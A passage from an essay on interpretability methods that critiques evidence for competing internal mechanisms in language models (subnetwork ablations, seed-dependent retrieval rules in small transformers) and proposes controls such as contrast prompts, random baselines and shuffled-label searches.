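Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the Hydra effect, in which a backup takes over only after an ablation. They think their subnetworks coexist when the model runs normally. The evidence for that is incomplete, because each subnetwork achieves its perfect score with the rest of the model switched off. When either one is removed, GPT-2 chooses the right name only about 46% of the time, even though more than 90% of the other subnetwork's connections remain. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes. The search could also account for some of the subnetworks' performance, since choosing a thousand connections out of more than 30,000 is itself a form of training.

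A set of heads that restores the right answer may be one of many that would. In Pythia-6.9b, two sets of four heads did so with no head in common, and it would be a mistake to call either set *the* mechanism that lost. For claims about competition, this non-uniqueness mostly limits which heads can be named as the losing mechanism. It doesn't explain why those heads restore the right answer, which still needs an explanation.

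### The same accuracy with different rules

Separate training runs can also produce models that use different rules but are equally accurate. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, August 2026) describes small transformers (26 million parameters) trained on artificial documents containing contradictory statements. A document might state five times that a box is red, then once that it is blue, with statements about other things in between. When asked for the colour, the model should give the latest value. In every training document the latest value is also the rarest, so a model could learn to give either the latest value or the rarest one and score equally well.

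To separate the rules, Liao and Liang rewrote four of the five "red" statements as "blue". Blue is still the latest value, but red is now the rarer one, so a shift towards red suggests that the model relies on rarity. They trained models with three random seeds in each of 25 settings, which varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the last update and the question.

All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate, but their responses to the edit differed widely. In one setting, the edit shifted the answer towards red in 10% of documents for one seed, 48% for another and 98% for the third. Sampling error within a run was about 2.5 percentage points, so either extreme would have looked conclusive to a researcher with one model. The seeds differed by more than 30 points in 13 of the 25 settings. Editing a statement about something else had almost no effect, so editing alone doesn't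 explain the differences.

The test also gave clear results before the models had learned either retrieval rule. Early in training, the models copied whichever value stood at a fixed distance from the end, without looking up the box. At the last check before they abandoned this shortcut, 32 of the 75 runs shifted strongly towards the more frequent value. Someone expecting the two rules to compete would have wrongly concluded that one had won. The models abandoned the shortcut at a time that was much more consistent across seeds, and they did so earlier when the old value was repeated more often.

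Liao and Liang edited the input rather than tracing components, so they infer different internal rules from different responses. Their result also depends on two rules that never disagree during training, but recall and copying often disagree in ordinary text, so training favors a particular balance between them. The risk that a finding won't recur in another training run is greatest for finer distinctions, such as whether a model follows the latest of several statements or the least repeated. Most internal studies of a released model examine a single run, so they can't show which findings would recur.

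### Controls that can answer the objection

A contrastive study can still provide good evidence for two mechanisms if it includes tests that a mere division into positive and negative numbers would fail. Several explanations of the same component should make different predictions, and the iPhone prompts show how few variations this can take. Each cell gives the word that the component favours over the other:

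| What the component does | "iPhone was developed by Google" | "Chrome was developed by Apple" | "iPhone was developed by Apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from the prompt | Google | Apple | Apple |
| Recalls the fact | Apple | Google | Apple |
| Lowers the copied word's score | Apple | Google | Google |
| Always prefers "Google" | Google | Google | Google |

The first prompt alone can't distinguish copying from a fixed preference, or recall from suppression, but the three prompts together distinguish all four explanations. A component that contributes only noise will show no stable pattern across many sets of prompts. Committing to the predictions before running the new prompts makes it harder to relabel a component afterwards to fit the results.

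Components chosen on one kind of conflict should also work on another. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), a study of steering, uses two datasets as its main settings and reserves three others to test whether its method transfers to different forms of conflict, other kinds of fact and memorized phrases.

Matched random baselines show how often randomly chosen components do as well as the selected ones, and shuffled labels test the search. The researcher randomly reassigns which runs count as right or wrong, repeats the whole search, and records the strongest component it finds. A real finding should be stronger than the strongest component from nearly every shuffle. Shuffling doesn't rule out confounds, however. If the failing prompts are all longer, components that respond to length will pass easily, and only better-matched prompts can exclude them.

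Patching in both directions is useful too, but agreement isn't enough. Sandoval reports success both ways, but on a single pair of numbers.

Few published claims meet most of these standards. The best tested may be the claim that two late heads in GPT-2 small suppress copying. It held up when Campregher and colleagues compared those heads with random ones, and when they ran their version of the test in the table's last column. This claim is narrower than the original one that facts compete with copies. Halawi and colleagues' account of false labels also does well, because the heads they chose on a toy task held up on other datasets and against random heads.

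Three other studies each have one strong control. Jin and colleagues tested their attention heads on other relations, Pham and colleagues avoided badly matched prompts by training a clean copy of each model, and Paraselli and colleagues tested a rival explanation directly.

The parentheses and Bible-verse results fall short mainly because their test items are too similar to rule out a simple bias. Even in the stronger studies, the main experiments lack controls that repeat the search with shuffled labels or test whether retraining the model from a different random seed produces the same mechanisms.
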